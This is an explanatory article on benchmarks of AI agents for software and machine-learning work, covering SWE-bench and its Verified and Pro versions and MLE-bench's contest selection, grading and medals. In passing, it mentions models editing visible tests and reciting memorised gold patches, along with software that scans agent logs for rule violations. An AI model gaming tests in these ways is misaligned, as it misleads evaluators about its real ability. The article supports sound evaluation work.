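# Benchmarks of AI agents on software and machine-learning research work: SWE-bench, MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench

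## What these benchmarks measure and how an agent is scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored by a fixed method, that researchers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench, MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench, which appeared between 2023 and 2025, test technical work done on a computer. SWE-bench consists of bug reports and feature requests from real software projects, and the system has to change the code to resolve them. MLE-bench is a collection of past contests in machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. RE-Bench has seven problems of the kind that AI research engineers work on, such as making a training script run faster, and the system tries to get the best result within a time limit. In PaperBench, the system is given a published machine-learning paper and has to reproduce its results from scratch.

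These benchmarks test agents. An agent is a language model (a program that reads and writes text, like the one behind ChatGPT) together with the software that lets it act on a computer over many steps.

### Why researchers built them

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) created *SWE-bench*, the oldest of the four benchmarks, because hard coding tests were scarce. They argued that most tests at the time consisted of self-contained problems with solutions a few lines long. They wanted tasks that the best models would fail but whose answers a computer could easily check. Repairs to real software are hard enough, and they can be checked with the tests that well-kept projects already have. They are also closer to the work that buyers of AI coding tools want done.

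OpenAI's researchers also built MLE-bench and PaperBench for use with safety frameworks, in which large AI developers name levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. The automation of AI research is one of the capabilities these developers watch for. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) and *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) both offer their benchmarks as measures for the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as these stood in 2023 and 2024. *PaperBench* warns that models able to replicate research and then improve on it might speed up AI development until little time remained to assess the risks. METR, the research group behind RE-Bench, works on the same problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured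 capabilities.

If a benchmark scores models too low, a company may pass over a good coding tool and lose some productivity, while a safety team that relies on the score may get no warning of a dangerous capability. OpenAI had the safety use in mind when it revised SWE-bench. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explained that some of the original tasks were hard or impossible to solve, so scores understated what models could do. OpenAI released 500 tasks that software developers had screened. It is harder to determine what a good score proves for a safety framework, because that depends on how well the score predicts performance on real work.

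### From exam questions to work on a computer

Most tests of language models resemble a written exam. One example is HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The model receives the opening of a function and a description of what the function should do, and it writes the rest. The benchmark then runs the finished function against an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The model never runs its own code and gets no feedback on its mistakes. Four years later, *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) found that AI evaluation still relied mostly on pairs of an input and a reference answer.

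The projects in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, far more than a model could take in at once in 2023. Jimenez and colleagues therefore used a search program to pick out files that shared words with the bug report, and the model wrote its correction from those. It could not open other files, as an engineer would. When the selected files were limited to 27,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the search found none of the files that needed editing in almost half of the cases. Claude 2, the best model in that first test, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

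Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe an agent's work as a loop. The model reads the record of everything that has happened so far and writes a response, which may contain a command, such as opening a file or running a test. The environment carries out the command and returns the result, which may be an error message. The scaffold adds the response and the result to the record, and the model reads it and responds again. In 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues counted 1.88 million of these commands, or tool calls, and 25.58 billion tokens, an average of about 31 calls and 426,000 tokens per attempt.

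Long tasks make agents harder to evaluate because an early misreading can spoil all the work after it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts by the same agent at the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then follow different strategies to the end. Even so, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% within a single year, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers.

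### The parts of an agent benchmark

A *task* is one problem, with its instructions, materials and condition of success. The *environment* is the computer the agent works on and anything it can reach from there. For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues gave each agent a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 gigabytes of memory and one graphics processor, and forbade it to look at solutions online. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues gave agents $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models and let them browse the web, except for sources blacklisted for each paper, which include the paper's original code.

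An agent consists of a *model*, which produces text, and a *scaffold*, the program around it that supplies tools, prompts, memory and a search procedure and decides when to stop. PaperBench's main experiment used a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter, a web browser and a tool for reading long files. It runs in a loop until the model ends the attempt or time runs out. The same model can score very differently under another scaffold, so a score measures the model and scaffold together.

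A *run* is one attempt at one task, from the instructions to the final submission. The *time budget* is the total working time allowed on a task, whether in one run or summed over several. Chan and colleagues allowed 24 hours per MLE-bench contest. PaperBench's rules set no time limit, but Starace and colleagues stopped their agents after 12 hours per paper for practical reasons. The people who attempted RE-Bench had eight hours per task.

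The *grader* is whatever decides how well the agent did. SWE-bench uses a set of tests that are hidden from the agent and run on its code afterwards. Some of these tests failed before the human engineer's fix and passed after it, so they check that the problem is gone. Others passed both before and after, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent has to pass both sets. MLE-bench and RE-Bench use scoring functions, which compute a number such as the accuracy of a set of predictions or the running time of a program. PaperBench uses a language model that goes through a rubric, a long list of specific requirements, and marks each one as met or unmet. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one paper's replication, while the language model costs about $66.

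Grading with code is fast and consistent, as Anthropic notes, but it can reject a valid solution that takes an unexpected form. A language model can grade open-ended work, but its verdicts vary between runs on the same work, and someone has to check them against human judgement. Either kind of grader should check the result rather than the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

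A *metric* turns the grades into one number. The *human baseline* is how people performed on the same or comparable tasks. MLE-bench takes its baseline from the leaderboards of Kaggle, the website that hosted the contests, while RE-Bench and PaperBench take theirs from experts the researchers recruited. SWE-bench has no human baseline, although the developers who screened its tasks for OpenAI estimated how long each repair would take.

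| | SWE-bench | MLE-bench | RE-Bench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Source of tasks | Issues and their fixes in 12 Python projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site | Past Kaggle contests | Research-engineering problems written for the benchmark | Papers from ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference |
| Number of tasks | 2,294 (500 in the Verified subset) | 75 | 7 | 20 papers with 8,316 rubric requirements |
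| What the agent hands in | A patch, that is, a set of edits to the code | A file of predictions | Depends on the task: a faster program, a trained model, a prediction | A code repository with a script that reproduces the results |
| Grader | Hidden tests | Scoring function, then comparison with the contest's leaderboard | Scoring function for each task | Language model applying a rubric |
| Metric | Share of issues resolved | Medal rate | Normalised score | Average replication score |

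The same percentage means different things on SWE-bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench. An agent that scores 50% on SWE-bench has fully resolved half of the issues and gets no credit for partial fixes to the rest. On MLE-bench, a medal rate of 50% means that half of the attempts would have won at least a bronze medal on Kaggle. On PaperBench, an agent could score 50% without fully replicating any paper, because the replication score is the weighted share of requirements that a submission meets.

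RE-Bench's normalised score places a result between two fixed points:

(result − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

RE-Bench gives the starting solution a score of 0 and the reference solution a score of 1, so how much a 0.5 is worth depends on how good the reference solution was. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a newer engineering benchmark with a similar formula, cautions that scores of this kind are not percentages of human capability. For their analysis, Kwa and colleagues instead turned each RE-Bench result into a pass or a fail. An agent passed if it reached the average score of the people who had worked on the task for seven to nine hours.

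### Repeated runs: pass@k and best-of-k

An agent that fails a task today may solve it tomorrow with nothing changed. Researchers therefore often run it several times and report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose that an agent has made n runs at a task and c of them succeeded. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k for that task as

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

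where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the probability that k runs, picked at random from the n, are all failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the probability that the pick contains at least one success. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of this figure over all tasks.

If an agent succeeds in c = 2 of n = 8 runs, the chance that one run picked at random is a failure is 6/8, so pass@1 is 25%, the plain success rate. For k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them include only failures. That is about 21%, so pass@4 is about 79%.

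Chen and colleagues show that calculating the chance of at least one success directly from the success rate gives a biased estimate. With a success rate of 25%, that method gives 1 − 0.75⁴, or only 68%. It amounts to putting each run back before drawing the next, so the same failure can turn up several times among the four.

An agent's score can rise substantially when it is allowed several attempts. On MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues counted a medal as a success and found that the success rate of OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. Each attempt could last up to 24 hours, so eight attempts allowed up to 192 hours per contest.

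Pass@k assumes an oracle that knows the tests and picks out the successful attempt, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Users of a coding tool seldom have one. Chen and colleagues' best model solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt, and with 100 attempts at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When they had to choose one of the 100 without consulting the tests, and took the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain had come from the oracle.

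Pass^k instead measures the chance that all k attempts succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues report both measures for DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, under one of their scaffolds. It solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. The 52.9% is probably more useful to a safety team that wants to know whether a model can do something at all, while an engineer who plans to leave the agent unsupervised needs it to work every time and should care more about the 15.5%.

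When attempts are scored on a scale rather than as pass or fail, the counterpart of pass@k is *best-of-k*, the highest score among k attempts. Three runs with scores of 20%, 30% and 50% have an average of 33% and a best-of-3 of 50%. Starace and colleagues used best-of-3 for people, taking the best of three experts' attempts at each paper as the "expert" score. The best of several attempts can never be lower than their average, so a comparison between people and agents is fair only if both sides get the same k.

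An average over runs is also uncertain, and its *standard error* estimates how much it would typically change if the whole set of runs were repeated. The standard error equals the standard deviation of the scores across runs divided by the square root of the number of runs, so quadrupling the number of runs halves it.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview on all 500 tasks ten times under a second scaffold. Scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, with an average of 31.4%, a standard deviation of 1.0 points and a standard error of about 0.3 points. A single run, which is common practice, could have produced any of the ten scores. Across their twelve configurations, the gap between the lowest and highest runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a new model's lead of two or three points in a single run may be due to chance.

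*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score, as Chan and colleagues do for MLE-bench and Starace and colleagues do for PaperBench. Their standard errors reflect how much scores vary between runs, but not how much they would vary with a different choice of tasks. That second source of variation may well matter more for a benchmark with 20 papers (PaperBench) or seven problems (RE-Bench) than for one with 2,294 issues (SWE-bench).

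## SWE-bench: fixing issues in real software, checked by hidden tests

The 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench come from the public records of 12 open-source Python projects. Each project keeps its files and their full history in a *repository*. Users who find a bug or want a new feature open an *issue*, a page that describes the problem. A programmer with a solution submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers *merge* it into the code if they approve. A merged pull request that settles an issue therefore provides both a problem and an accepted solution. It often also includes tests, which can be used to check other solutions.

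### From pull requests to tasks

Jimenez and colleagues chose projects from the most downloaded Python packages, because widely used software tends to have good documentation and thorough tests. They collected 93,139 pull requests. They kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, it referred to an issue that it resolved (a program searched for phrases like "fixes #24"), and it changed at least one test file. This left 11,407 pull requests.

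A program then split each remaining pull request into the edits to test files, which became the hidden tests, and all other edits, which became the gold patch, or human solution. The agent receives the title and text of the issue and the code as it stood just before the pull request. Jimenez and colleagues left out anything posted after the programmer's first saved change because it might reveal the solution.

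Jimenez and colleagues eliminated most of the candidates by running tests. For each candidate, they installed the old version of the project, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the gold patch and ran the tests again. They kept a candidate only if at least one test failed in the first run and passed in the second. They also removed candidates that would not install or run, and those whose tests called a function introduced by the gold patch, because an agent cannot guess a function name that the issue never mentions. About one pull request in 40 became a task. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 850 tasks, and Flask, a smaller web framework, supplied 11.

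Nearly all of this ran automatically, except for setting up the software for each release of a project. Jimenez and colleagues see that as an advantage because they can add new tasks with little human work. The drawback is that nobody had to check whether each issue gave enough information to pass the tests.

### Two sets of tests and one verdict

The two test runs also produce two sets of tests, and an agent has to pass every test in both. FAIL_TO_PASS contains the tests that went from failing to passing, and PASS_TO_PASS contains those that passed both times. The grader ignores tests that failed both times and tests that the gold patch broke. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

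When an agent submits its patch, the grading program takes a fresh copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The program tries to repair any formatting errors in the patch, and the task counts as failed if the patch still does not apply. A test missing from the results also counts as failed.

Jimenez and colleagues recorded how often patches partly succeeded but got no credit under the all-or-nothing rule. In one version of their 2023 experiment, they gave Claude 2 the files edited by the gold patch, and it produced 1,078 patches that could be applied. Of these, 110 resolved the issue. Another 26 passed all the FAIL_TO_PASS tests but broke something else, and 35 passed some of the FAIL_TO_PASS tests. The remaining 907 passed none of them, so partial credit would have raised that model's score only slightly. The rule also makes practical sense, because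 a maintainer would not want a patch that fixes one feature and breaks another.

The tests check what the code does, not how well the agent wrote it. In one scikit-learn task, a routine crashed when it received true-or-false data. Claude 2 wrote a new conversion function, while the human programmer used an option in an existing function. Both patches passed, although Jimenez and colleagues considered the human one cleaner and more efficient.

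### A two-line fix in Django

The task django__django-11099 takes its name from the project and the number of the pull request. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported that Django accepted some usernames it should have refused. Django checks usernames against a regular expression, a pattern that describes which texts are acceptable:

`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The `^` marks the start of the text. The square brackets list the permitted characters, which are letters, digits and the underscore (all covered by `\w`) and four punctuation marks. The `+` after the brackets means "one or more of these", and the `$` marks the end of the text.

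In Python, however, `$` matches both at the very end of the text and just before a final newline (the invisible character that ends a line). The name "alice" followed by a newline therefore passes the check, even though the brackets do not permit newlines. A website could end up with two accounts whose names look identical on screen.

Grosse suggested starting the pattern with `\A` and ending it with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. A programmer working on the fix found that `^` and `\A` behave the same way in this code, so he kept `^` and changed only the ending. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the gold patch because a model had recited it from memory. The patch replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines of one file, because Django has separate validators for names in plain English letters and names in any script. Django's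 published source code still contains both corrected lines.

The agent receives Grosse's report and the old code. It has to find the right file, which is easy here because the report names the module, and then edit the patterns. The hidden tests check that the validators reject usernames ending in a newline. These tests fail with the old patterns and pass with `\Z`. An agent that corrected only one validator would fail the task. An agent that used `\A` as well as `\Z`, as Grosse suggested, would pass, although its patch would differ from the gold patch. The PASS_TO_PASS tests catch patches that break other behavior, such as a pattern so strict that it rejects ordinary usernames.

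Grosse's report practically contains the fix. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that suggested fixes are not uncommon in the benchmark. They consider such tasks realistic because real bug reports often propose a fix and many projects ask for one, though other researchers had called the suggestions leaked solutions that make the tasks unrealistic. Brand and Denain are right about realism, but a task like this one mainly tests whether an agent can apply a fix and reveals little about whether it could have found the cause of the bug itself.

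### Why a test of software repair counts as evidence on AI research

SWE-bench tests general software engineering, not machine-learning research. Its projects include tools for building websites, writing documentation, plotting charts and doing algebra. About a tenth of the tasks come from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, but in those tasks the agent repairs the library. It does not choose a research question, design an experiment or interpret a result.

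People still cite SWE-bench scores as evidence of whether agents can do research because much of machine-learning research consists of writing and repairing code. An agent that cannot navigate an unfamiliar codebase is unlikely to automate a laboratory's work. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of "model autonomy" in its safety framework, where completing software tasks unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level. OpenAI noted that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of that level and needed to be supplemented with other evaluations.

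A low SWE-bench score is stronger evidence about an agent's research ability than a high one. An agent that is excellent at fixing bugs may still choose poorly which experiments to run, but one that fails at most small repairs probably cannot build and maintain research code. A low score supports that conclusion only if the tasks are solvable, and many of the original ones were not.

### SWE-bench Verified

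In one of the tasks that worried OpenAI, a user reported that scikit-learn ignored an option called `copy` and asked whether this was intended. To pass the hidden test, an agent had to make the program warn that the option was deprecated, using the exact words the maintainers had chosen in a pull request discussion that the agent could not see.

To find such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 developers experienced in Python. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks themselves and used them as an entrance test for the developers. The developers then reviewed 1,699 tasks that OpenAI had picked at random from SWE-bench, with three people judging each task independently. They rated two things on a scale from 0 to 3:

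- whether the issue left out information that a programmer would need
- whether the FAIL_TO_PASS tests would reject valid solutions

A rating of 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. The developers could also report other serious faults in a task, and they estimated how long the software issue would take to fix.

OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so one reviewer's objection was enough to exclude a task. By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had inadequate descriptions and 61.1% had unfair tests. Some had both problems, and OpenAI excluded 68.3% altogether. To choose the final 500 from the roughly 540 left, it kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take more than an hour and picked the rest at random. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter had probably removed some sound tasks. Later audits found that it had also missed some bad ones.

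GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench with the best open scaffold and 33.2% of Verified. Part of the rise could have come from easier tasks. Reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for 77.8% of the original tasks and for more than 90% of those in Verified. OpenAI therefore compared scores among tasks with similar time estimates. Scores rose there too, as expected if the filter had removed impossible tasks. However, an agent may find a clearly written issue easier than a vague one even when an engineer would need 30 minutes to fix either, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of removing unfair tasks from the effect of keeping easier ones.

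### What the 500 tasks contain

Nearly half of the tasks in Verified come from Django, up from 37% in the original benchmark. Brand and Denain found that the five largest projects account for over 80% of the tasks and the five smallest for about 8%. They cite an analysis by Amazon that classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

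Most of the repairs are small. The table combines the reviewers' time estimates with Brand and Denain's averages for gold patch size.

| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | Number of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | not reported |

The times are guesses by people who read the tasks without solving them, and they may be too low. Brand and Denain report that METR had engineers make four of the repairs in the "under 15 minutes" group, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole scale, and an engineer who already knew the project might have been faster. The amount of code changed is easier to measure. In the sample used for METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the average gold patch changed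 about 17 lines, compared with 32.8 in the original SWE-bench.

The selection process favours small repairs at two stages. A pull request that resolves a specific issue and comes with its own tests is more likely to be a contained bug fix than a redesign. The reviewers then removed issues with unclear goals, although an engineer could have clarified some of them by asking a question. Working engineers also have to design new features and make sense of vague requests, but few tasks in Verified require either. The tasks are also fairly old, with half of the issues dating from 2020 or earlier and some already 12 years old when Brand and Denain wrote their review.

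Published scores do not all cover the same 500 tasks. Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* that it uses 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. Some of their tests need internet access, for example. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The omissions probably matter little, since leaving out Epoch AI's 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

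Epoch AI also instructs the model not to modify the tests in the repository. Without this instruction, a model might rename a function throughout the project and update the visible tests to match. The code could work correctly, but the hidden tests would fail because they use the old name.

### SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that produces data and evaluations for AI developers, introduced *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder benchmark on the same principle. They objected that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines, as the username fix does, and that models had probably seen the benchmark's code in training. By early 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro instead.

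| | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,294 | 500 | 1,865 |
| Projects | 12 | 12 | 41 |
| Languages | Python | Python | Mainly Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript |
| Average lines changed | 32.8 | About 17 in METR's sample | 107.4 |
| Weight of the largest project | Django, 37% | Django, nearly half | No more than 100 tasks |
| What the agent reads | Original issue | Original issue | Rewritten issue with added requirements |
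| Access | Public | Public | 731 tasks public, 1,134 private |

Every gold patch in Pro changes at least ten lines, and the average patch changes 4.1 files. Deng and colleagues estimate that a professional might need hours or days for some tasks. Pro has at most 100 tasks per project, so a model can't earn a high score by knowing one codebase especially well, as it could with Django in Verified.

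Deng and colleagues took their tasks from changes in each project's history, many of which had no proper description. One change was described only by a line saying that an app could now import contacts in a newer file format. A human writer expanded this into a full issue with steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behaviour. Writers also added a list of requirements to each task, based on what the hidden tests check. If the tests call new functions, the agent also receives their names and locations. Jimenez and colleagues had excluded such tasks because nobody could guess the names.

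A task from Open Library, a website that catalogues books, shows how detailed these instructions can be. The agent has to add Google Books as a source of book information when Amazon has none. The requirements state that if Google returns more than one match, the program must log a warning and skip the book. They also give the name of the function that fetches the data, `fetch_google_book`, and the file it belongs in.

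Without the requirements and function names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, in a test that allowed each agent 50 turns and $2 per task. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to valid solutions that failed because the tests checked for something more specific. This probably explains much of the drop, but the requirements also settle design questions that an engineer would otherwise have to work out. Deng and colleagues describe the standard setting as a test of carrying out a detailed specification, with the ambiguity removed. So although Pro requires much more code than Verified, it leaves the agent fewer decisions about what to build.

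Before accepting a task, Deng and colleagues ran its tests several times with the gold patch applied and dropped the task if the results varied. People also removed tests that were too broad or unrelated to the description. A correct solution can still fail if it takes a form the tests do not allow for, which Deng and colleagues list among the benchmark's limitations.

To keep the tasks out of training data, Deng and colleagues restricted the open-source part of Pro to projects with copyleft licences, such as the GPL. These licences let anyone use the code but require derived works to carry the same licence, which gives companies with proprietary models a legal reason to avoid it. The code is still on the public web, so the licences can only discourage companies from training on it. When OpenAI probed models for memorised answers in 2026, it found fewer and milder cases on Pro than on Verified,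 and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. But Pro was only a few months old, so the licences may not be the only reason.

Deng and colleagues divided the tasks into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, and anyone can download them. OpenAI reports scores on this set, and so does the Center for AI Safety, as described in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.
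- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects. Scale AI keeps the tasks private so that it can later check whether models have become suspiciously better at the public ones.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale AI bought from startups. It publishes the scores but not the code.

In the first results, GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, and no model exceeded 17.8% on the commercial set. The size of the gap depends on the settings. Under the limit of $2 per task, GPT-5 resolved only 25.9% of the public set. Deng and colleagues take the low commercial scores as a sign that business software is harder to work with. Models may also do better on public projects because the code was in their training data. If so, the public score would overstate how useful an agent would be to a company whose code was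 not in that data.

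## MLE-bench: building models for past Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, which belongs to Google, hosts machine-learning contests that almost anyone can enter. An organisation posts a problem, some data and a rule for scoring solutions, and often offers prize money. In 2019, for example, researchers at four British universities asked contestants to predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in a molecule. Calculating this with quantum mechanics takes days or weeks per molecule. The contest, which had a first prize of $12,500, is now one of the 75 tasks in MLE-bench.

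### How a Kaggle contest works

The organiser divides the data into a training set, which includes the correct answers, and a test set, which doesn't. Contestants train a model on the training set and submit its predictions for the test set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kaggle scores these predictions. Kaggle splits the test set at random into a public and a private part, without telling contestants which examples are in which. Scores on the public part appear on a public leaderboard during the contest. Kaggle reveals the scores on the private part only at the end, and these decide the winner.

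*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes the private leaderboard as a safeguard against overfitting. Contestants can often submit up to five times a day, and someone who keeps every change that raises the public score may end up with a model that suits the examples used for that score and does worse on new ones. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests and found little overfitting, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy even among the best submissions. But Chan and colleagues had come across some cases, and chose the private leaderboards as MLE-bench's standard of comparison.

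### How the 75 contests were chosen

Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed contests. They dropped the "community" contests, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and had 586 left. They then went through these by hand, and at least two machine-learning engineers screened each contest that made the final set. The main requirements were that

- winning a medal takes skills that machine-learning engineers use today
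- the description contains everything needed to solve the problem
- a program can compute the score without Kaggle's servers
- the data are not in wide use outside Kaggle, as the best-known teaching datasets are
- the training and test data come from the same distribution, so that a new test set can be cut from the training data.

Chan and colleagues kept 75 competitions, with total prizes of almost $2 million, and set aside seven more for people to use while developing agents. The selection requirements favour clearly defined problems with a single score to improve. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research often includes working out the problem, the data and the metric.

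MLE-bench labels each competition by complexity, based on the estimated time an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time taken to train models.

| Complexity | Estimated working time | Contests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 2 hours | 22 | Spotting cacti in aerial photographs |
| Medium | 2 to 10 hours | 38 | Predicting magnetic interactions in molecules |
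| High | Over 10 hours | 15 | Finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls |

A sensible solution may fall far short of a medal, so a medal may be hard to win even in a contest labeled "low". The estimates also assume today's tools, so a contest that was hard in 2013 may be labeled low because a standard library now handles most of the task. Chan and colleagues expect to revise the labels as tools improve.

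### Why most test sets had to be rebuilt

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a contest ends, so nobody else can score new submissions. For most contests, Chan and colleagues therefore made a new test set from part of the public training data and left the rest for the agent to train on. In a few cases, such as a contest on detecting insults in online comments, the answers were public, so they kept the original test set.

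The new test set usually contains 10% of the original training data, but Chan and colleagues made exceptions. A contest on New York taxi fares had 55 million training examples and a test set of 9,914. A 10% share would have been more than 500 times the size of the original test set, so they took 9,914 examples instead. The scroll contest had only three training samples, and they moved one of them to the test set. Some of the new test sets are very small. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists 29 images for a contest on cleaning up scanned documents and 64 recordings for one on identifying birds, down from 72 and 323 in the original test sets. Luck affects scores more when the test set is this small. In the study by Roelofs and colleagues, the few contests with large gaps between public and private scores usually had very small test sets or faulty splits.

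Chan and colleagues checked that the old and new test sets were comparable by scoring each contest's example submission, which is provided to show the file format, on both sets. The scores were similar. They also report that example and gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboards.

The check with example submissions is weak. In the molecule contest, the example predicts 0.0 for every pair of atoms, so its score depends only on how large the true values are. The check would reveal a test set with unusual answers, but not one that is easier because it closely resembles the training data. The rebuilt test set of a speech-recognition contest has this problem, since some of its speakers also appear in the training data. A model that has learned their voices has an advantage the human contestants lacked.

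Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025) object in *KompeteAI* that comparing scores on a new test set with the original private leaderboard biases the evaluation, so they built a smaller benchmark from recent contests. In a conference talk, Chan and colleagues agreed that the comparisons with humans are "not apples-to-apples", although they expect scores to be comparable on average. Averaging over 75 contests reduces random errors but can't remove a consistent bias. The direction of any such bias is unclear, because agents have less training data than the contestants had, but faulty splits probably help them.

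### What the agent does in a run

The agent receives the contest's description and data and has 24 hours on a machine with one Nvidia A10, a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. It must write code that trains a model, run the model on the test set and save the predictions in a CSV file with one row per prediction. In the molecule contest, each row contains the ID number of an atom pair and the predicted strength of its interaction.

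The grader compares these predictions with the true values. Each contest has its own metric, and the molecule contest uses

score = (1/T) Σₜ ln( (1/nₜ) Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| )

The inner sum adds up the absolute differences between the true value yᵢ and the prediction ŷᵢ for the nₜ atom pairs of one type. Dividing by nₜ gives the average error for that type. The outer sum averages the logarithms of these errors over all T types. Lower scores are better. The logarithm makes a given percentage improvement count equally for every type. An agent that halves its average error on all of them lowers its score by ln 2, or about 0.69.

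During the run, the agent can send its file to a validation server as often as it likes. The server reports whether the format is valid, with an error message if it isn't, but gives no score. A human contestant would have seen a public score after each submission, but the agent has to estimate its own, usually by testing its model on training data it has set aside.

These estimates are noisy, so agents sometimes submit a solution that isn't their best. Chan and colleagues graded GPT-4o's best attempt so far at every hour of a longer run, and its medal count sometimes fell because the scaffold had replaced a better solution with a worse one. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) had an agent make several independent attempts at each contest. The attempts that the agent estimated to be best ranked, on average, 6.8 percentile points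 lower than those with the best hidden scores.

The agent must make its predictions with a model it has trained or run, and may not fill in answers from its own knowledge. Chan and colleagues supply software that searches the agent's logs and code for violations of this rule and of the ban on looking up solutions.

### From a score to a medal

Chan and colleagues saved a copy of each competition's private leaderboard in 2024. The grader finds where the agent's score would have ranked on that leaderboard, then applies Kaggle's medal rules, which depend on the number of teams in the competition.

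| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams + 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams + 0.2% of all teams |

In a contest with 80 teams, an agent needs to place in the top 32 for bronze, the top 16 for silver and the top 8 for gold. With 1,500 teams, bronze goes to the top 150, silver to the top 75 and gold to the top 13, which is 10 places plus 0.2% of the number of teams. An agent that beats 70% of the field would therefore win bronze in the small contest and nothing in the large one. Kaggle intends a medal to represent a similar achievement in both, since large contests usually attract more strong teams.

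MLE-bench applies these rules to every contest, including some where Kaggle awarded no medals. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) rightly cautions that a medal assigned by the benchmark differs from one won in a live contest.

The distance between an ordinary score and a medal varies enormously. *MLZero* (2025) lists the scores needed in the low-complexity contests, including these four:

| Contest | Better scores are | Median team | Bronze | Gold |
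|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cacti in aerial photographs | Higher | 0.9991 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Signs of blindness in eye scans | Higher | 0.8889 | 0.9145 | 0.9305 |
| Dog breeds | Lower | 0.4721 | 0.0460 | 0.0005 |
| New York taxi fares | Lower | 3.5974 | 2.9237 | 2.8338 |

In the cactus contest, a nearly perfect model earns no medal, even though a perfect one earns gold. In the dog contest, where lower scores are better, the median team would have needed to cut its score by about 90% to reach bronze.

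### What the medal rate shows and hides
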